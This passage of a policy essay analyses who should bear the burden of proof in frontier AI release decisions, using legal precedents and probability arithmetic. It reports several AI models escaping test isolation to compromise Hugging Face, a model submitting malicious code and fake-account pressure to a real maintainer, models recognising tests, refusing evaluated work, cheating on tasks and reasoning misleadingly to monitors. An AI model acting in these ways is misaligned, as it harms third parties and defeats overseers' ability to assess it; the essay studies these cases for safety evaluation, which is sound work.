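- **Capability.** Model M gives novices material help towards a biological weapon.
- **Access.** People who would use that help to do harm could get it.
- **Safeguards.** The protections around Model M would not stop them.
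- **Severity.** The resulting harm would be catastrophic, and likely enough to be unacceptable.

The challenger needs all four elements, so the developer can defeat the claim by defeating one. Testing focuses mostly on capability, but a developer can concede capability and still argue for release. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company still planned to release the model broadly, but would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. In the terms above, OpenAI accepted the first element and contested the second.

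The claim that Model M is safe enough to deploy needs a different list:

- **Coverage.** The developer has identified every dangerous capability that matters.
- **Control.** For each one, Model M stays below the red line, or safeguards prevent its misuse.
- **Sufficiency.** Meeting those conditions keeps the overall risk acceptable.
- **Scope.** All of this holds for the users, tools and period of time that the developer has in mind.

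Sufficiency is easy to overlook. Buhl and colleagues point out that a developer does not establish sufficiency just by showing that it followed its own safety framework. The safety case must also justify the framework's thresholds.

Disproving one claim does not prove the other, because the two lists are not exact opposites. Suppose the developer shows conclusively that Model M gives novices no help with biological weapons. The challenger's claim fails, but the developer still has not proved that Model M is "safe enough". That claim covers all capabilities, and Model M might still be able to run a large cyberattack.

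A safety case can also fail when the model is harmless. If the challenger shows that the developer chose its red lines arbitrarily, sufficiency is unsupported and the safety case fails, but Model M may still be harmless. Likewise, the CrowdStrike example undermines a premise in DeepMind's argument but shows nothing about what Gemini 2.5 Pro can do.

The claim that a model is safe enough and the claim that it is too dangerous can both be false if they use different thresholds, even when the risk is measured perfectly. Suppose the developer has to meet the target in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, a yearly chance of catastrophe below one in ten million, while a challenger who wants to stop a release has to show a chance above one in ten thousand (an invented figure). If everyone agrees that the chance for Model M is one in a million, neither side can prove its claim, so whoever carries the burden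 loses even though the facts are certain. The two claims are exact opposites only if a rule-maker defines them with the same list of harms and a single threshold.

### Capabilities that are on nobody's list

In a lawsuit, the law fixes the elements before the parties collect evidence, so Mrs Catrett knew she had to prove exposure. But the elements for Model M depend on a list of dangerous capabilities, and models sometimes turn out to have abilities that were missing from the list or underrated in it.

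For example, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, reports that each company, working independently on tests of models it had not released, discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws are mathematical, so they are as old as the methods themselves. They do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They are moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027.

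This was not a complete surprise. The companies wrote that they test models for cryptographic ability before release. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described two attacks found with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to resist quantum computers, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

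The severity of the harm had changed by December. A challenger who had relied on the July results to oppose the release of a more capable model would have had evidence of capability but not of serious harm. With the burden on the challenger, the developer could have won early on the element of serious harm, and the ruling would have been correct on the record. A challenger who had argued only about biological weapons would have been worse off, like the plaintiffs in *Kadrey*, who left their best theory out of their complaint.

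Putting the burden on the developer helps because coverage is then an element the developer must prove, and a challenger can object that the list is incomplete. White's condition still applies to that objection, so the challenger must name what is missing. "Model M may have some ability that nobody has thought of" is true of every model, and no developer could answer it. Barrett and colleagues made a usable objection when they observed that DeepMind's framework covers human misuse, automated AI research and misaligned models, but not combinations of these, such as a person misusing a model that is also scheming.

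A rule-maker could make coverage provable by asking for evidence of a search instead of proof that nothing remains to be found. The developer would show who looked for unlisted capabilities, by what method, and whether outsiders checked the work. Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes a risk identification report of this kind. Asking for evidence of a search seems the most sensible version of the element, though a careful search can still miss capabilities.

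A list can also contain the right item and fail because the developer misjudges the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI decided in August to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. Most of the text dated from December 2023. Cyberattacks were already a known danger when one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. New monitoring was not running on that model because, according to its chief scientist, OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats as an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes this quickly.

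### Risk that changes after the decision

A final judgment ends a dispute between the parties, apart from appeals and a few exceptions. That works for a case like *Celotex*, because nothing that happened after the ruling could change whether Louis Catrett handled the company's asbestos in 1971. But the danger from Model M depends partly on what happens after the decision to deploy it. Users find better prompts, other companies build tools around the model, the developer trains it further, and someone works out how to get past its safeguards.

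Developers themselves cause much of this change. DeepMind's safety case depended on the model lacking certain abilities, including awareness of its own situation, but Barrett and colleagues note that this awareness also makes a model more useful as a product. DeepMind could therefore expect to build in an ability that would undermine its own argument. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. OpenAI's guidelines for training, as Bu describes them, are similar in that a plan to pause every affected run takes effect at once if a new problem appears that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security hole.

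A court order that requires or forbids future conduct is a closer parallel to a release decision than a final judgment is. The court can change the order later, and the party that wants the change generally has to show that circumstances are different. If a release decision worked this way, the burden could move without anyone intending it. The developer would have to show before release that Model M is safe enough, and after release the challenger would have to show that something had changed.

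Whether the developer must prove safety again or the challenger must prove danger can decide the result. Suppose the standard is again 0.75, and every reasonable reviewer puts *p* at 0.1 on the day of release and at 0.4 a year later, after better tools have appeared. The developer needs *p* below 0.25, so it wins at first. If the safety case expires after a year and the developer has to prove the point again, it loses and Model M comes off the market. If the challenger has to prove danger to reopen the case, it needs *p* above 0.75, so Model M stays. An expiry date in the scope of a safety case therefore also determines who carries the burden later. Neither arrangement helps much if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them.

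### Use inside the company

So far "deployment" has meant release to customers. Buhl and colleagues define it more broadly, as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, which can include the developer's own. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Internal deployment differs from development in that the system is doing useful work.

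The distinction matters more as companies hold back their strongest models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November on debates at both companies, using more than two dozen anonymous sources. According to the report, many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely, and one option under discussion was to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment. The report describes opinions, not test results, but Anthropic's own spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

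If deployment means release to customers, then by default a model whose developer fails to prove safety stays inside the company, where staff may go on using it. A challenger who wins keeps Model M from the public but may change nothing else. For biological weapons, that could be most of what the challenger wanted, since a novice outside the company cannot use a model that only employees can reach. The access element would then depend on whether dishonest employees or thieves could misuse the model.

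For other dangers, internal use may be worse. Kwon and Casper explain that companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let them read private code, change experimental code or start training runs. The model's own actions could cause harm, even without a malicious user. The list of elements would have to include what the model can access and who monitors it.

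The break-in at Hugging Face shows that harm can come even earlier. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models were running with reduced safeguards in internal cybersecurity evaluations when they got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Nobody had yet decided to release the models, so a burden of proof that applied only at release would have come too late. The harm also occurred during the kind of testing that produces evidence for a safety case.

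A safety case for one setting does not carry over to another. DeepMind's argument about scheming covered internal deployment and relied on oversight inside Google. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that a customer who acquires the model does not get that oversight, so the claim may no longer hold. Barrett and colleagues found even the internal scope vague, because DeepMind had not specified whether "internal" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android.

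One solution is to treat each stage as a separate decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Models in research stay in isolated environments, internal deployment calls for alignment tests and close monitoring, and external deployment adds protection against large-scale misuse. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation even earlier, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It describes full safety cases for training as an aspiration.

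A rule-maker could assign the burden separately at each of these points and give each its own elements and default outcome. Internal deployment is the hardest to fit in, because there may be no moment when anyone asks for a decision. Kwon and Casper describe how a model can pass gradually from experiments to daily work while staff keep training it and connecting it to other systems. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, require large developers to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the European Union's main AI law covers internal deployment at all. Until someone decides when internal use needs a justification, the developer can begin using Model M without proving anything, and a challenger outside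 the company may not know that the model exists.

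## What a test that finds no dangerous capability shows

The developer of Model M tested it for dangerous capabilities and found none, so the developer can truthfully say that there is no evidence that Model M is dangerous. That statement would also be true if nobody had tested the model, or if somebody had shown conclusively that it cannot help a novice. Without a test, the lack of evidence is no reason to think the model is safe. A test that finds nothing is stronger evidence the more likely it was to find the capability in a model that had it, and it shows that the capability is absent only if that likelihood was very high.

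Steinman's proposal for when silence should count under *Celotex* relies on the same point.

### The inability argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, gave an early account of the inability argument. They compare an AI system that is too weak to cause a catastrophe to a robber who will not steal a diamond because he is an infant. In their version, the claim has to hold even if the developer removes every safeguard and publishes the model's weights. For Model M and biological weapons, the argument would run as follows:

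1. A red team, meaning testers who take the attacker's part, has listed the ways in which someone could use Model M towards a weapon.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe to run and which a model would have to manage if it could help in those ways.
3. Model M fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning (further training) on examples of how to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability Model M has at those tasks.
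5. Model M will stay incapable for as long as it is deployed, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
6. The red team is roughly as good as real attackers at finding ways to cause harm.

Only step 3 is a test result. A developer that announces it tested Model M and found nothing has stated step 3 but omitted the others, including the premise that the test would have found the capability if the model had it. Clymer and colleagues state this premise as step 4 and concede that researchers do not understand well when it holds. Fine-tuning can fail to bring out a capability because the model would do the task in a different way from the examples, because the training itself goes wrong, or because the examples are too few or too alike. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training.

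Step 2 can fail as well. One of their sample proxy tasks is to answer more than half of a set of questions about developing biological weapons. A model could do badly on these questions and still help a novice who has a textbook and only needs someone to explain it. A trial with novices tests the disputed claim more directly. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet included such trials alongside automated tasks and a public set of biology questions.

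Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety to cover what testers miss. The developer runs easier versions of the dangerous task, and if the model fails those too, small improvements after release are unlikely to make it dangerous. They think inability arguments can be very strong for weak models such as GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they expect the argument to stop working as models become more useful, because a system that could do half of the world's mental work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too.

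### How much a clean test changes the probability

Let *p* now be the probability, before the test, that Model M has the dangerous capability. The detection rate *s* is the probability that the test finds the capability in a model that has it, and *q* is the probability that a model without the capability passes. After a clean test, the probability that Model M is dangerous is

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*q*]

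The probability that a model is dangerous even though it passed the test is the chance that it is dangerous and the test missed it, divided by the total chance of a clean result. That total is the chance that the model is dangerous and the test missed it plus the chance that it is safe and passed. A decision-maker would compare the resulting probability with the standard of proof.

If safe models always pass (*q* = 1), the results are:

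| Detection rate *s* | Probability of danger after a clean test, if it was 20% before | The same, if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody looked) | 20% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.25% | 1.0% |

If Model M starts with a 20% chance of being dangerous and passes a test that would catch half of all dangerous models, it still has about a one in nine chance of being dangerous. If earlier models from the same developer came close to the red line, 50% may be a fairer starting point, and the chance that remains after the same clean result is three or four times as high.

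A low *q* also makes a clean result less informative. If the test wrongly flags one safe model in five, a clean result at *s* = 0.9 leaves a 3.0% chance that the model is dangerous, instead of 2.4%. If safe and dangerous models pass equally often, a clean result doesn't change that chance at all.

The detection rate is usually lower than it looks, because several things all have to go right. Suppose the red team has a 90% chance of thinking of the relevant danger, the proxy task has a 90% chance of tracking it, and elicitation has a 90% chance of bringing out the capability. If these chances are independent, *s* is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If the probability that a model has the dangerous capability was 20% before the test, it is then 6.3% after a test that finds nothing.

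Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. To lower the probability that a model has the capability from 20% to 0.1%, a test would need a detection rate of about 0.996. A developer that also relies on safeguards does not need the test to lower the probability that far, because a model can have the capability without causing a catastrophe. But if a developer relies on inability alone, it has no other way to lower the risk.

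The probability *s* that the test finds a capability when the model has it is also hard to estimate. The obvious method is to try the test on models known to have the capability. If the test finds it in 29 models out of 29, testers can be 95% confident that *s* is at least 0.9. To be equally confident that *s* is at least 0.99, they would need 299 out of 299, and there are nowhere near 299 separate frontier models to try. Testers could train the capability into models on purpose, but it may then be easier to find than if it had arisen unintentionally. In practice, testers have to judge *s* from how the test was carried out and what has gone wrong in other tests.

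### How hard the testers tried

Developers have sometimes tested models with less effort than ordinary users would make. According to its log of safety policy changes, Anthropic found in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques (Anthropic, 2026). These included letting the model reason step by step and taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models. It also admitted that it had not designed one group of tests to establish the margin of safety its policy called for, because its methods could not predict that margin with confidence.

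METR found that seven of the twelve company safety policies published by March 2025 included an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. The policies of Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and Nvidia did not. A company may state this intention and still test poorly, but if a company has not stated it, a test that finds no dangerous capability should get a lower *s* unless the company describes what its testers did.

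How much a test shows depends heavily on the number of attempts. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's AI testing body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

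If each run had the same independent chance of producing this behavior, a tester would have had only a 21% chance of seeing it in one run and about a 90% chance of seeing it at least once in ten. A tester who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model had this tendency would have lowered that estimate to 17% after one clean run and to 2.3% after ten. The incident concerned what the model was inclined to do rather than what it was able to do, but the arithmetic is the same for an ability that a model shows only occasionally.

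### Models that recognise a test

More attempts do not help if the model behaves differently whenever it notices that it is being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on this that followed up the July incident. In the worst of the July runs, Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), nobody was harmed.

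The researchers built 100 simulated scenarios. Each gave a model a cybersecurity challenge with a specified target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Another AI system generated the responses to the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge.

Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did it.

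Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 therefore look much better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of samples, and when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of this kind 45% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. In the formula, *s* may have fallen in the same models that had the best results.

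In 89% of samples, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly identified its tool results as made up. It still attacked in about a third of those samples. Such attacks may overstate what the model would do to real people, so a model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort results that show danger as well as results that don't.

A score of zero can also have different explanations. When Opus 5.5 held back, it reasoned mainly that the attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 reasoned mainly about practical obstacles, so it might attack if the attack were easier. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to continue, and the researchers thought it might have scored higher in a longer test. These explanations come from the models' written reasoning, which may be incomplete or misleading.

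The result also depends on whether the test asks a model about an action or gives it the chance to act. In a separate experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues returned Mythos 5 to the moment before its attack in July and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As they added more, Mythos 5 increasingly answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When they let it carry on with the task instead, it continued the attack in every sample. It still attacked in three of 25 samples after they added an explicit instruction not to. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that doing so would cause harm, so a test that only asked questions would have found no problem with most of them.

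This evidence concerns conduct in cybersecurity exercises and does not show that any of these models hides knowledge of biology or deliberately does badly on capability tests. But a developer who wants to rely on a clean test of Model M has to consider that possibility, and the AISI results show that recent models can tell a good deal about the tests they are in.

### Models that may underperform

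Testers have begun to look for deliberate underperformance. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR used an AI system to review the model's reasoning during tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that this helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. In the same review, METR also found many cases in which the model had cheated on its tasks. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how it had built and tested the model made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

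This is better evidence than a score alone, because METR tried to rule out one way the score could be wrong. But it depends on the model's written reasoning being a fair guide to what the model is doing. The AISI investigation gives some reason for caution, because Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it by making a harmful action look acceptable. METR, however, was looking for signs that a model was underperforming on purpose, and a model could reveal those even while reasoning badly about other matters.

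A simpler problem is that a model can pass a test by refusing the task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused the work. Those refusals don't show whether the models would have sabotaged the work if they had attempted it. Likewise, if Model M refuses to discuss pathogens, its developer doesn't learn what it knows about them. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the test run on a model that has been trained to attempt the task.

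### Tests that models outgrow

A tester can show that a model lacks an ability only by finding tasks that the model fails. If the model passes nearly every task in a test, the result is only a lower limit on what it can do.

METR's work on software tasks ran into this problem in early 2026. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs for it. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. Cotra (2026), who had by then joined METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model was close to the limit of what the tests could measure. The tests included few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had guessed how long a person would take instead of measuring it.

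If a safety policy had set a limit of 40 hours, the best estimate for Opus 4.6 would have been less than a third of the limit, but the upper end of the interval would have been well above it. A developer could have truthfully reported the low estimate, and a challenger would still have been right to reply that the test had not ruled out that the model exceeded the limit.

METR responded by making the tests harder. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), presented results for public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and open-ended tasks that call for judgement.

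The longer tasks take a lot of time to build. Having two specialists each do fifty 32-hour tasks, to measure how long a person needs, would take 3,200 hours.

The open-ended tasks are hard to score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In both cases, testers looked for an ability and did not find it, but the result depended on the scorers' opinions and gives little idea of how close the models came. A proxy for "material help towards a biological weapon" has the same weakness if experts have to decide what counts as material.

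Rapid progress therefore raises *p*, because each new model starts closer to the red line, and lowers *s*, because the tests were built for weaker models. If *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and *s* falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the chance of danger after a clean result rises from 2.4% to 33%.

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

A tester can show that a model has a dangerous capability with one good demonstration. If novices using Model M do far better than novices without it, the developer cannot rebut that result by pointing out that most other tests found nothing. To show that the model lacks the capability, the developer needs the whole inability argument. Many test results establish neither conclusion, and somebody must then decide what to do with a model that nobody has shown to be dangerous or safe.

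Anthropic faced this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and required stronger safeguards for models that reached them. The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as METR quotes it, was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. Testers were to compare what these people could achieve with the model against what they could achieve with the online resources available in 2023.

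When Anthropic announced the new safeguards, it explained that the policy required them if a model reached a threshold, and also if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had decided that the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not need them, but it could not decide this for Opus 4. Anthropic wrote in its full report that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on key tests, so "we could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard", the third of its AI Safety Levels.

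Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 with classifiers (separate AI systems that screen questions and answers for weapons content) and more than 100 security controls to protect its weights. It did rule out the need for the next level of protection. It also left open the option of removing the new protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Under the policy's wording, the developer bore the burden of persuasion and had to apply the safeguards unless it established a margin of safety. Anthropic's announcement nevertheless presents the decision to apply them as voluntary caution that the policy "allows", rather than as a requirement. The difference did not matter for Opus 4, because Anthropic applied the safeguards, but it would matter for a company that wanted to avoid them.

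OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. OpenAI treated the system as High capability in biology, the level at which its own framework called for stronger safeguards. It did not have definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But it had said earlier that year, in a statement quoted by METR, that versions of its deep research model without safeguards were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

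In both cases *p* was high before the final tests. Opus 4 was clearly stronger than a model that had already prompted the company to prepare for ASL-3, and ChatGPT agent followed a model that was close to having the capability. A clean result from an ordinary test would not have made *p* very low. Neither decision is evidence that the model had the capability, and a challenger would be misusing it if they cited it as proof of danger. Companies would have a reason to be less cautious if they expected others to treat caution as an admission of danger.

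Both companies could also choose something between releasing a model and withholding it. The unresolved question led to a release with safeguards, which is easier for a developer to accept than a ban. But Anthropic acknowledged that its classifiers needed some extra computing power and would sometimes block legitimate requests.

### What the companies' policies ask for in 2026

Ruling out dangerous capabilities has since become difficult in areas other than weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to argue affirmatively that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. It made much of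 that argument anyway, in a published report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Since version 3.0 it has had to publish a roadmap of safety goals and Risk Reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's board, request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The policy still has thresholds, and version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, revised the one for new chemical and biological weapons.

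When a test is uncertain, quantifying the risk is better than answering yes or no, because a report can then give the probability before and after a clean result. It also gives the company more room for judgement. Under the 2025 wording, failing to establish the margin had a fixed consequence, whereas an estimate has a consequence only if somebody has decided beforehand which numbers are too high.

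OpenAI's rule has been less settled. The version of its Preparedness Framework that METR quoted in March 2025 allowed deployment only if the risk score, after safeguards, was "medium" or below. It left open how sure OpenAI had to be of the score, which is the question that arose with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI decided in August 2026 to rewrite the framework.

### When repeated clean tests carry weight

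A developer can fairly object that no test will satisfy a challenger who always answers that the testers might have missed something. If several competent teams look for a capability in different ways and none finds it, that is evidence that the model lacks it, and a challenger who gives that evidence no weight is assuming that *s* is zero without showing why.

Suppose three teams test Model M, and each test has a detection rate of only 0.5. If the tests are independent, a dangerous model passes all three with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, so the three tests together have a detection rate of 0.875. If the probability of danger starts at 20%, it falls to 11% after one clean test, 5.9% after two and 3.0% after three.

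Additional tests keep lowering the chance that a model is dangerous only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose that chance is 20% before testing and each test catches half of dangerous models, but 20% of dangerous models would pass every test, because they recognise all the tests or because every team uses the same inadequate proxy task. Three clean results then leave a 5.7% chance of danger, compared with 3.0% if the tests failed independently, and no number of further tests of the same sort can bring it below 4.8%. After the first few tests, the developer would do better to pay for one without the shared weakness than for ten more of the same sort.

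Tests that find no dangerous capability are most convincing when the testing teams chose their own methods, at least one team used a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and the teams have shown that their tests detect the capability in models that have it. The evidence is stronger if the model also fails much easier tasks. The developer has to report every test, because if a company runs ten tests and publishes only the three that found no dangerous capability, those three are not independent pieces of evidence.

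AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the July incident on the same day, but they had shared transcripts and discussed their findings while they worked. That probably improved both analyses, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between two teams that had never spoken. Outsiders also need to see the evidence, but in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

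A developer can also lower *p* before anyone runs a test, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. If Model M never saw the relevant biology, a clean test confirms what its developer already had reason to expect. The benefit may not last if others can retrain the model. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists an October 2026 study of open-weight protein models, in which filtering the training data worked well as a safeguard but did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. A clean test of such a model covers the version the developer released and gives little evidence of what the model could do after someone else fine-tunes it.

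For weak models the standard can be much lower. Older and stronger models may have been in public use without giving novices this kind of help. If that puts *p*, the probability before testing that the model has the capability, at one in a thousand, then a negative result from a test with a detection rate of only 0.5 lowers it to about one in two thousand. A challenger who wants more testing should have to give a reason to think *p* is higher.

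## Arguments for putting the burden on the developer or on the challenger

*Celotex* leaves open who should carry the burden of proof, but courts and economists have long studied that choice. They mostly ask which side wants to change things, which side can get the evidence, and which mistake would do more harm.

### How courts choose

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) concerned Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities in Montgomery County, Maryland. A federal statute requires school districts to write an education plan for each disabled child, and parents who think the plan is inadequate can demand a hearing. Brian's parents demanded one and asked the county to pay for a private school. The statute did not specify which side had the burden of proof. The hearing judge put the burden on the parents, called the evidence close and ruled for the county. After a federal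 court decided that the county should carry the burden, the same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents.

The Supreme Court voted six to two to put the burden back on the parents because they were the ones seeking relief. Justice O'Connor started from the ordinary rule that plaintiffs must prove their claims, and quoted a treatise's explanation that a plaintiff "generally seeks to change the present state of affairs".

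This rule gives no clear answer for Model M, since both sides want a change. The developer wants to release a model the public does not have, and the challenger wants to stop the developer from doing something it would otherwise be free to do. The status quo could be either the model's absence or the developer's freedom to release it. Which one it is depends on whether the law already requires permission to release a model, and that is much of what the two sides dispute.

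The parents' best argument was about access to evidence. Courts have sometimes held that a party should not have to prove facts "peculiarly within the knowledge of his adversary". O'Connor accepted that schools have a natural advantage in information and expertise, but thought Congress had already dealt with it. Parents can examine all the school's records on their child and get an independent evaluation, at public expense if they disagree with the school's. The school must explain its plan in writing, and parents who win can recover their lawyers' fees.

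An outside challenger to Model M usually has no comparable rights. O'Connor left the burden on the weaker party because the statute gave that party the means to meet it, so her reasoning supports putting the burden on a challenger only where the challenger can see the developer's evidence. But she also cited the treatise's observation that parties very often have to prove things their opponents know more about.

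Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, thought that whoever proposes a plan should have to show it is adequate, and that carrying the burden would push schools to write better plans. In her account, the county offered Brian a suitable placement only after the federal court had put the burden on it. One case is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a burden can change what a party does outside the hearing.

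*A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (Sanchirico, 2008) concludes instead that when a dispute is about how one party behaved, putting the burden on the other party gives the first the strongest incentive to behave well. On this view, a developer might take more care if the challenger had to prove carelessness. But a release decision depends largely on what a model can do, so the finding seems more relevant to a lawsuit after an accident than to a safety case.

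In *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, Hay and Spier (1997) mainly argue that a well-placed burden reduces the cost of litigation by reducing the information the parties have to send to the court. If the party with the burden has no evidence to offer, the court can rule without hearing from the other side.

To apply this to AI models with invented figures, suppose that convincing evidence about a model costs a developer $1 million and a challenger $5 million, that one model in ten is dangerous, and that both sides already know which one. If developers carry the burden, they pay to prove that the other nine are safe, an average of $0.9 million per model. If challengers carry it, they pay only for the dangerous one, an average of $0.5 million per model. Putting the burden on the challenger is therefore cheaper, even though its evidence costs five times as much.

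Nobody knows in advance which frontier model is dangerous. Testing all ten models to find out would cost developers an average of $1 million per model and challengers $5 million. Putting the burden on the challenger saves money only if the challenger knows which models to test, and an outsider rarely does.

### Weighing the two errors

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that lawyers have given surprisingly little justification for the usual 50% standard. In medicine, he notes, nobody would choose surgery just because a patient was more likely than not to have a disease. They would also consider how much the operation helps people who are ill and how much it harms people who are not. Kaplow thinks the comparison is close for rules about future conduct, such as licensing doctors and nuclear power plants. Deciding whether to release a model is a decision of this type.

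Let *p* be the probability that Model M is dangerous, *H* the loss from deploying it if it is dangerous, and *B* the loss from blocking it if it is safe. Deploying Model M has an expected loss of *pH*, and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*. Deployment is the better choice when

*pH* < (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as *p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, as in an ordinary civil case. If *H* is 100 times *B*, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%.

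Counting models gives the same answer. Suppose 1,000 models have the same test results as Model M and 20 of them are dangerous. Releasing them all would cause a loss of 20 × 100*B*, or 2,000*B*, while blocking them all would cause a loss of 980*B*, so the decision-maker should block them. If only five were dangerous, the loss would be 500*B* from releasing them all and 995*B* from blocking them all, so the decision-maker should release them.

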